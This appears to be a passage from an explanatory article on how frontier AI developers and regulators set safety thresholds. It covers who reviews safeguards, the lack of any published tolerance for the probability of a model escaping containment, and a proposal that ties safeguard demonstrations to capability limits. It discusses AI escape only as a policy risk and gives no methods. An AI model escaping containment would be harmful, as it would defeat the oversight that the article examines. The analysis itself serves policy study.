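The people who judge whether a safeguard meets such a standard mostly work for the developer or sit on its board. Google DeepMind refers cases to internal councils. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the foundation's board can oversee them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers also set, in their own policies, the conditions under which they would halt development.

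No laboratory or regulator appears to have published the probability of escape that it will tolerate. Aviation regulators, by contrast, expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, such as more than $1 billion in damage from one incident, which helps to set *H* but not *p* or *T*.

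Part of the reason is that nobody can yet reliably calculate the other side of the inequality. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers are only beginning to turn tests of their safeguards into estimates of the remaining risk. But a company can choose its tolerance, *T*, before it can measure the risk. If it waits for the test results, it can set *T* at whatever level its containment already meets.

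A proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, reported on 1 December 2026, would have companies show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability limit. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Even a good measure of capability would only determine when a company has to show that its safeguards are adequate. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.
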